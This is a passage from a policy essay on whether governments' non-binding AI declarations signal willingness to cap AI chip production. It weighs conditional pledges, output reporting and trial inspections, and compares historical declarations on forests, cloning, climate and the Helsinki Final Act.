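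A government's failure to limit its chip industry unilaterally is very weak evidence that it would reject limits that other countries also accepted. This doesn't make its signature on a summit declaration any more informative, because the declaration doesn't state the conditions under which the government would accept limits. But it is a reason to ask governments what those conditions are.

### Pledges with conditions

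A useful conditional pledge would name a limit, the other governments that have to accept limits of their own, a starting date and a method of checking. Each of the four main suppliers would have something different to offer:

| Government | What it could offer to limit | What others could count |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | AI processors | Wafers leaving the factories that make them |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Memory stacks shipped |
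| Netherlands | Extreme-ultraviolet machines | Machines delivered and still in service |
| Japan | Specialised chemicals, wafers and coating equipment | Deliveries to factories that make AI chips |

The Dutch government, for example, could promise to license no more than 30 new extreme-ultraviolet machines a year if Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States and China passed laws limiting their own part of the supply chain. (The number is invented.) Others would learn far more from this promise than from another endorsement of safe and trustworthy AI.

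An unwilling government could still make such a pledge if it thought the condition would never be met. Suppose it would gain 2 units of goodwill from the pledge and lose 40 if the cap took effect. It would then gain on average by pledging as long as the chance of the cap taking effect was below 5%. This chance may be tiny at first, so the first pledge is weak evidence of willingness. Once several other producers have made matching pledges and the chance reaches 50%, an unwilling government would expect a net loss of 18 units and should refuse. The last pledges are therefore the strongest evidence, provided that governments can't easily back out when the conditions are met.

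Observers would also have to read the conditions carefully, because a government that wants to look cooperative without risk can demand that every country join first. A more credible condition would require only the main producers, or countries with a set share of world capacity, to join. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which cut production of the CFCs that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only once countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had joined.

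A law that takes effect automatically when the other governments act would be harder to abandon than a statement. Before passing one, a parliament would hear from the companies that stood to lose money, and a government's willingness to face their opposition would also be some evidence of its commitment.

### Reporting chip production

Governments could start by publishing how many AI chips, memory stacks and lithography machines their companies make. Publishing these figures would cost much less than capping production, and would provide the baseline that any later quota would need.

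Comparing countries' reports would help expose false figures. Suppose each AI processor needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If Taiwan reported making 400,000 processors while South Korea reported shipping 4.8 million stacks to the factories that assemble them, there would be enough memory for 600,000 processors. Taiwan would have to explain the difference, which might have an innocent cause, such as a stockpile. To hide extra processors, the two governments would need to falsify their figures together.

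Reporting would still be only moderate evidence that a government is willing to accept limits. A government might publish production figures to attract investors or warn of shortages, without intending to limit production. If 60% of willing governments and 30% of unwilling ones agreed to report, a government's agreement would raise the estimated probability that it is willing from 10% to about 18%. Companies would object to showing competitors their monthly output, so governments might have to publish national totals after a delay of several months. TSMC dominates production in Taiwan, so even a national total there would reveal a great deal about its output.

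Reporting could also encourage the growth it was supposed to prepare governments to limit. If producers expected future quotas to depend on past output, each would want to report as much as possible, and might build factories sooner to claim a larger share. Negotiators could reduce this temptation by announcing at the start that they would base quotas on figures from a year that had already ended.

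### Trial inspections

A government could also invite foreign inspectors into one chip factory for a month to see whether they could count its output without learning its production secrets. Agreeing to this trial would be weaker evidence of willingness to accept limits than agreeing to full inspection. Full inspection can deter governments that plan to cheat because it might catch them exceeding a cap, but during the trial there would be no cap to exceed.

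In the earlier inspection example, any government gained 10 units from being trusted and lost 6 from exposing secrets, and one that planned to cheat expected to lose another 9 from being caught. A trial removes the expected loss of 9. Both types of government would lose at most 6 and gain 10 if others took the trial as proof of good faith, so both would accept, and accepting would not be evidence of good faith. An unwilling government would have a reason to refuse only if it thought a successful trial would make a cap much more likely.

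The host could make the trial more revealing by holding one production line at an agreed level during the inspectors' visit. It would then give up some orders, and the inspectors could check whether it had moved the work to another line. Even so, a large chipmaker could afford a month of this for good publicity, and an unwilling government could compensate it.

Trials would still be worth holding for their technical results. The figure of 6 for lost secrets is invented, and nobody can say what the real one is until inspectors have tried to count wafers in a working factory. If they could count from a loading bay, without seeing the machines, inspection might expose few enough secrets for a willing government to accept it. If they had to follow wafers through the whole process, TSMC and Samsung would probably resist, and a refusal by Taipei or Seoul would be weak evidence of either government's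 view of a cap.

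## Declarations that produced no treaty

Governments sometimes adopt a declaration because they tried and failed to agree on a treaty. In other cases they never meant to write one. Several such declarations are decades old, so observers can compare what governments signed with what they later did.

### Forests and the right to clear them

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments opened treaties on climate change and biodiversity for signature. Several industrial countries had wanted a third, on forests. Developing countries led by Malaysia and India resisted, partly because they thought countries that had cleared their own forests long ago were trying to control everyone else's. The negotiators settled for the United Nations' *Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles for a Global Consensus* (1992), usually called the Forest Principles.

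The Forest Principles contain no target or deadline for slowing forest loss. They affirm that states have a "sovereign and inalienable right" to use their forests, including by converting them to other uses. They call for richer countries to provide more money, and discourage unilateral restrictions on the timber trade that conflict with international obligations. They say countries should take action on reforestation "as appropriate".

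An observer in 1992 could have learned more from this wording than from the signatures. A government about to accept a limit on clearing forests would have had little reason to insist on its right to clear them, so the wording was fairly good evidence that some governments were unwilling to accept one. Outsiders would still have had to find out which governments had asked for the wording.

The preamble left room for a treaty. Governments called the principles a "first global consensus" and agreed to keep reviewing whether they were adequate for further cooperation. They kept talking for decades, set up the UN Forum on Forests in 2000, and in 2007 adopted another text with "non-legally binding" in its title. In 2014 a group of governments, companies and campaigners set a goal of halving the loss of natural forests by 2020, but the world missed it. At the Glasgow climate summit in 2021, more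 than 140 countries pledged to halt and reverse forest loss by 2030. The later pledges were much more precise but still non-binding.

Satellites now make it possible to track progress every year. The world lost 4.3 million hectares of tropical primary rainforest in 2025, according to the World Resources Institute's *Tropical Rainforest Loss Drops 36% in 2025, but Fires Threaten Global Progress* (2026). Argus Media's *Forest loss fell in 2025, but from record high* (2026) reports a record loss of 6.7 million hectares for 2024. The 2025 loss was still 46% higher than a decade earlier, and Butler Nature's *Why falling forest loss in 2025 isn’t a turning point yet* (2026) puts it far above the level needed to meet the Glasgow target. Annual loss would have to fall by an average of 860,000 hectares each year to reach zero by 2030.

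Tropical forest loss from causes other than fire fell by 23% in 2025 to its lowest level in a decade, according to Mongabay's *Tropical forest loss falls in 2025* (2026). The World Resources Institute attributes much of the overall decline to Brazil and sees the results as a sign that strong policies and enforcement can work.

It is harder to credit the Glasgow declaration with changing policy. Brazil endorsed it under President Bolsonaro, whose government had weakened environmental enforcement. Enforcement grew stronger after President Lula took office in 2023. Brazil remained a signatory under both presidents, so the election was a much better guide to what would happen to the forest.

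Even with satellite data, people can argue about whether a government has broken its word. Global Forest Watch (2026) explains that these data record disturbances to tree cover, which are not the same as deforestation. A government could blame a year of heavy losses on drought and fire, sometimes correctly. Commitments about chips are easier to judge in this respect, because chips are made deliberately.

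### Cloning and a divided vote

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning, which would create a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Hardly any government defended the practice, but the United States and others wanted the treaty to also ban therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create cloned embryos to obtain stem cells for medical treatment. Governments could not agree on this. In November 2004 the UN gave up on a treaty and decided to write a declaration instead, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

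Governments usually adopt declarations by consensus, but the UN Declaration on Human Cloning went to a vote. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) gives the committee figures, and the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) gives those for the full assembly.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
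|---|---|---|---|
| Legal committee, 18 February 2005 | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| General Assembly, 8 March 2005 | 84 | 34 | 37 |

Another 36 countries were absent from the second vote, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning*, so 44% of the UN's members voted for the declaration. C-Fam, which opposes cloning, says in *General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human Cloning* that at least six of the absent countries asked to be recorded as supporters. Those six would bring the share to 47%. One supporter claimed "undeniable moral and political authority" for the text, while opponents argued that such a split vote had deprived it of political weight, according to Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005).

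The wording is also ambiguous. Governments called for a ban on all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". Supporters could take this to mean that all cloning is incompatible with human dignity, while countries with research programmes could take it to mean that only some is.

The split vote was more useful to an observer than a consensus text would have been. Britain voted no, and its health secretary explained that the government opposed banning all forms of cloning because of what a ban would deny patients.

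Britain had already made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, so its vote against the declaration was not a refusal to limit cloning. Many of the countries that voted yes had no cloning research to give up, so their support required very little of them. A vote on capping AI chips could easily produce the same pattern, with dozens of countries that have no advanced chip factories in favour and a few producers against. The producers' votes, and their reasons, would be the ones to study.

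The failed negotiations also show the risk of seeking too broad a ban. The governments that wanted one ended up with no treaty even on reproductive cloning, which nearly everyone opposed.

### Copenhagen and a treaty with voluntary targets

The Copenhagen Accord is a mixed case, because a treaty followed but let each government set its own emissions target. The climate summit of December 2009 was meant to settle what would replace the first round of binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol. On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on the core of a short political text. Several countries, including Venezuela, Bolivia and Sudan, objected to its content or to the way a small group had written it, so the conference only "took note" of the accord.

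The Copenhagen Accord recognised the goal of keeping global warming below 2°C. Its two annexes were left blank for governments to fill in with their own pledges by 31 January 2010. The United States pledged to cut emissions by about 17% from 2005 levels by 2020. China pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45% over the same period.

China's pledge was precise but allowed its emissions to grow. If an economy triples in size and emits 45% less per unit of output, its total emissions are 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 times what they were. A pledge to make fewer AI chips per dollar of national income would likewise allow total chip production to grow.

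Governments brought the pledges into the formal UN process in 2010, began negotiating a new agreement in 2011, and adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. It is a treaty, and some of its duties are binding:

| A party to the Paris Agreement | Legally required? |
|---|---|
| Submits a new target every five years | yes |
| Reports its emissions and progress | yes |
| Takes domestic measures aimed at meeting its target | yes |
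| Chooses a target of a particular size | no |
| Meets the target | no |

Copenhagen's method of letting countries choose their own targets thus survived in a binding agreement, though some people regret that it let governments promise too little. A Paris treaty with binding targets might have lost several of the largest emitters. The Kyoto Protocol had set binding targets for industrial countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. The United States has also left the Paris Agreement twice, even though countries choose their own targets under it.

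A chip agreement on the same model would require every producer to publish its output and submit a production ceiling every five years. The ceilings might be too high to limit production, but they would show which governments were willing to submit low ones.

### The Helsinki Final Act

On 1 August 1975, the leaders of 35 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly every state in Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act. The signatories did not want a treaty, and recorded in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975) that the text was "not eligible for registration" under the article of the UN Charter that deals with treaties. Governments describe its commitments as "politically binding", according to Bond's *The Helsinki Final Act at 50* (2025).

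The Soviet Union mainly wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders. An American document in the Gerald R. Ford Library describes the Soviets as especially anxious to secure a clear principle against changing frontiers by force. In return, the Soviet Union accepted a principle on human rights and a chapter on matters such as family visits and the work of foreign journalists. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, remarked that the Soviets could write this chapter "in Swahili" for all the difference it would make (Pap 2025, *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process*).

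Under signalling theory, Kissinger had good reason to be dismissive. The Soviet signature showed that Moscow cared about borders, but it was little evidence of a new respect for human rights, because a government with no intention of respecting them would have signed the same bargain. If words matter only through what they reveal about the speaker, the human rights passages should have had no effect.

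People soon found a use for the commitments in the Helsinki Final Act, helped by three of its provisions. The signatories confirmed the right of individuals "to know and act upon" their rights. Each government promised to publish the text and make it known as widely as possible. Governments also agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how far they had carried out the Act, which gave critics a date to work towards.

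In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov gathered a few activists in a Moscow apartment to monitor Soviet compliance with the Helsinki Final Act, according to the National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016). KGB head Yuri Andropov reported to the Soviet leadership that Orlov had pressed an American diplomat to get Washington to use the group's information at the Belgrade review meeting. Similar groups appeared elsewhere in the Soviet bloc. The Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* says that American embassies began assigning diplomats to keep in touch with independent thinkers.

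Foreign governments also used the Act. Pap reports that they had usually raised individual cases in private, but increasingly did so in public after the Carter administration changed American policy at Belgrade. Americans used the Act at home too, when the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, cited their government's human rights commitments abroad to demand action on racial discrimination.

### How governments become trapped by their own words

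Political scientists call one version of this process *rhetorical entrapment*. A government endorses a principle, sincerely or not, and later can't openly reject what the principle implies without losing credibility. Schimmelfennig developed the idea in the 2001 article *The Community Trap* to explain why the European Union agreed to admit countries from Central and Eastern Europe.

Most members of the European Community had reasons to keep the central and eastern European applicants out. In the early 1990s, only Britain, Denmark and Germany among the twelve members pushed for an early and firm commitment to admit them. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose subsidies to poorer newcomers, and France feared that Germany would gain influence. The applicants had little bargaining power because they accounted for no more than about 5% of members' external trade on average. The members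 initially offered them association agreements with no promise of membership, and individual governments blocked concessions on goods such as beef and textiles.

In 1993, the EU's member states promised membership to Central and Eastern European countries, and in 1998 they opened negotiations with the first five. Schimmelfennig attributed this to decades of speeches, because interests and bargaining power had not changed enough to explain it. During the Cold War, Western European leaders had often described their project as open to all of free Europe, which required nothing of them while the Eastern half couldn't apply. After 1989, the applicants and their supporters quoted this language back to them.

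The reluctant governments stopped opposing enlargement openly, though their preferences hadn't changed. According to a memoir by one of his advisers, President Mitterrand felt morally awkward about resisting it. In 1991 France signed treaties with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia in which it supported their hopes of membership. Hungary's prime minister then said publicly that he trusted Mitterrand's word, which made it more embarrassing for France to go back on it.

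Schimmelfennig notes that each step was usually small or did no immediate harm, but that each made the next harder to refuse. Suppose, for example, that accepting a limit would do an unwilling government 10 units of harm, and that each declaration it signs in favour of the principle makes refusing more embarrassing, which adds 3 units of harm. After three declarations, refusing would do 9 units of harm, so the government still refuses. After the fourth, refusing would do 12, so it accepts the limit even though it is no more willing than before.

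A government that foresaw being asked to deliver on a declaration would be more careful about signing. If signing the first declaration earned it 1 unit of goodwill, it should sign only if it thought the chance of being asked was less than one in three. This may be why some governments avoid even harmless-looking texts. Others may sign because they expect to be out of office by the time anyone asks.

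Entrapment differs from the usual account of audience costs because voters play little part in it. Few Western Europeans were enthusiastic about enlargement, and no government risked losing an election by opposing it. The pressure came from other governments and officials in Brussels, in a group whose members met constantly and cared about their standing.

Schimmelfennig acknowledges that he could not show directly that leaders gave way because they feared for their credibility. He relied mostly on their public statements, especially the absence of open objections. A government might also have kept quiet because it expected to block enlargement later. Still, the governments that had objected in private did not stop eight formerly communist countries from joining the EU in 2004, three years after the article appeared.

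Entrapment works only if the principle is fairly clear, the government cares what the others think, and it has no competing principle to cite in its defense. These conditions are hard to meet for AI chips, because a government can reject a production cap without contradicting the vague summit texts. Opponents of a cap could even use entrapment themselves, by quoting the New Delhi Declaration on making AI resources cheaper and easier to obtain and asking why governments that signed it now want fewer chips.

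### How much did Helsinki cause?

In *The Helsinki Effect*, Thomas (2001) makes the best-known case that the Helsinki Final Act mattered. He argues that it changed the agenda between East and West and gave opposition movements a common platform. He also argues that its human rights norms undermined one-party rule and contributed significantly to the largely peaceful revolutions of 1989.

One reason for doubt is that communist governments thoroughly suppressed the people who invoked the Act. In 1978 a Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in labour camps, followed by five years of exile. According to Pap, Douglas Selvage found from security service files that the services had crushed organised dissent across most of the bloc by 1980–82. In 1985 the CIA concluded that the Soviet authorities had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity. Bond calls the first decade's review meetings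 unproductive and says the communist bloc began to take its human rights commitments seriously only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

The KGB, however, told the Soviet leadership that the Moscow group could seriously damage the country's interests, which suggests that the regime did not regard the Act as empty words. This is only partial evidence, because the KGB also jailed critics who had never cited Helsinki. Andropov counted 860 political prisoners in December 1975, five months before Orlov founded his group.

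Dissidents also had binding law to cite. Charter 77, a famous Czechoslovak petition, relies mainly on two UN human rights treaties. The version in RFE/RL's *Text of Charter 77* (1997) opens with their publication in Czechoslovakia's official collection of laws, mentions that Helsinki confirmed them, and cites their articles by number throughout. According to a letter to parliament in the National Security Archive, Czechoslovakia ratified the treaties in November 1975, three months after Helsinki. The Final Act may have encouraged ratification, although the government had already signed the treaties in 1968.

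Selvage gives the Act a smaller role. Communist governments needed Western trade, credit and arms control agreements, so they couldn't completely ignore Western complaints or destroy the network of activists abroad. In this account, Western governments and campaigners used the Act to decide what to complain about, and the regimes listened because they depended on the West economically. Another historian, Oliver Bange, argues that Gorbachev conceded on human rights to get what he wanted on military security.

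In Eurozine's *How the Helsinki Final Act changed my life* (2025), a Slovak writer credits the Act with a direct impact on the collapse of the Soviet empire, but he only vaguely remembers the 1975 headlines, which he says he ignored because the communist press was celebrating.

The Helsinki Final Act is therefore evidence that words can matter as more than signals, but not that they are enough on their own. The Soviet signature revealed almost nothing about Soviet intentions on human rights, yet the text changed what dissidents could demand and what foreign governments could reasonably raise. Regular meetings helped, as did the fact that Western countries had something Moscow needed. The effect can disappear once a government stops caring about such things. Bond says that Russia under Vladimir Putin has violated all ten of the Act's principles.

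### First steps and substitutes

Supporters of declarations see them as a first step. Negotiators can agree on language while little is at stake and reuse it when they write a treaty. A voluntary scheme also lets governments find out what works. By the time diplomats met in Paris, they had spent several years submitting and comparing the climate pledges that began in Copenhagen. If Schimmelfennig is right, every endorsement also makes a later refusal more awkward.

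Critics reply that a declaration can take the place of a treaty, because ministers have something to announce, the public feels reassured, and officials spend years in a forum where any government can block progress. Tingley and Tomz's climate experiment offers some support for this worry, because a weak pledge made people less likely to prefer a stronger policy.

The forest and cloning cases are weaker evidence for the critics than they look, because in both, governments turned to a declaration after failing to agree on a treaty. The declaration can't have caused that failure, though it might have prevented a later attempt. To show this, somebody would need to find governments that would have supported a treaty but lost interest because they had a declaration. In the forest case, the countries that objected to binding limits in 1992 had reasons that didn't depend on the declaration's text.

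The Copenhagen Accord fits both views, because it was a step towards a treaty and may also have helped to replace the stronger one that many people had hoped for.

One clue to whether a declaration will lead to a treaty is whether it commits its supporters to negotiating one. In October 1996, governments meeting in Ottawa called for a legally binding ban on anti-personnel landmines, and Canada invited them to return and sign one by the end of 1997, which they did. None of the AI summit declarations calls for negotiations on a binding limit or sets a date for one.

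### Why eight cases can't give a success rate

The landmine declaration is one of four in the table below that led to treaties. The others are the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the 1963 UN declaration of principles on outer space, and a 1977 plan of action on the ozone layer. Together with the forest, cloning, Copenhagen and Helsinki texts, the list has four declarations that led to treaties and four that didn't, but this doesn't mean that a declaration has a 50% chance of leading to a treaty.

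An invented example shows how misleading such a list can be. Suppose governments adopted 200 declarations over some period, and ten led to treaties:

| Declarations | Treaty followed | No treaty | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With precise promises | 6 | 19 | 24% |
| With vague promises | 4 | 171 | 2% |
| All | 10 | 190 | 5% |

A researcher who studied all ten successes and ten randomly chosen failures would find a success rate of 50% instead of 5%. About one of the ten failures would have precise promises, so six of the seven precise declarations in the sample, or 86%, would have led to treaties, compared with 24% of all precise declarations.

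The sample would still show correctly how much higher the odds of success are for precise texts than for vague ones. Among all 200 declarations, the odds are 6 to 19 for precise texts and 4 to 171 for vague ones, a ratio of 13.5. In the sample they are 6 to 1 and 4 to 9, which gives the same ratio. Medical researchers use this method to study rare diseases. But it works only if the researcher picks cases at random from the successes and from the failures, and people remember declarations such as Helsinki because they were unusual.

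A fair sample would start with a list of declarations compiled without regard to what happened next, such as every non-binding text that ministers from at least 20 countries adopted between 1970 and 2005. Most would be obscure. The researcher would have to decide in advance what counts as success, since a treaty that repeats the declaration is very different from one that limits an industry. Several texts from one series of summits should probably count as one case. To find out whether declarations help cause treaties, the researcher would also need to examine similar problems on which governments adopted no declaration.

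A fair comparison would also give each declaration the same amount of time to produce a treaty. Governments adopted the two human rights treaties 18 years after the Universal Declaration, and the first ozone treaty eight years after the ozone plan. They opened the Outer Space Treaty for signature a little over three years after the declaration that preceded it, and the landmine treaty after 14 months. Someone who checked all four after exactly three years would have found only the landmine treaty, because the space treaty opened about six weeks later. The Bletchley Declaration is now three years old, so the lack of a resulting AI treaty is only weak evidence that none will follow.

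Given those limits, the eight cases are more useful for suggesting what to look for than for prediction. Signing committed governments to little in nearly all of them, including the successes, so a weak commitment doesn't rule out a later treaty. Not every treaty needed the great powers, either. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the landmine treaty, but each country that joined still gave up its own mines. Countries that stayed out would undermine a chip cap more than they did the landmine treaty.

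| Declaration | Cost to signatories | Precision | Monitoring | Key producers or powers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights, 1948 | Low at first | Named rights, few procedures | None at first | Soviet bloc abstained | Two treaties in 1966 |
| Outer space, 1963 | Low | Moderate | None | Both space powers supported it | Treaty in 1967 |
| Ozone plan, 1977 | Research spending | Detailed on research, no production limits | Regular scientific reviews | Main Western producers took part | Treaty in 1985, production limits in 1987 |
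| Landmines, 1996 | Moderate for states that used mines | Clear aim of a ban | None, but a follow-up conference | US, Russia and China stayed out of the treaty | Treaty in 1997 |
| Forests, 1992 | Very low | Low | Later discussions, no checks on compliance | Main forest countries took part | No treaty, more pledges |
| Cloning, 2005 | None for most supporters | Ambiguous | None | Britain and other research countries opposed it | No treaty |
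| Copenhagen, 2009 | Chosen by each country | Numerical pledges | National reports, limited review | US, China and India took part | Treaty in 2015 with voluntary targets |
| Helsinki, 1975 | Low at first, higher for the Soviet bloc later | Mixed | Review meetings and private monitoring groups | Both superpowers signed | No treaty, but a lasting standard and organisation |
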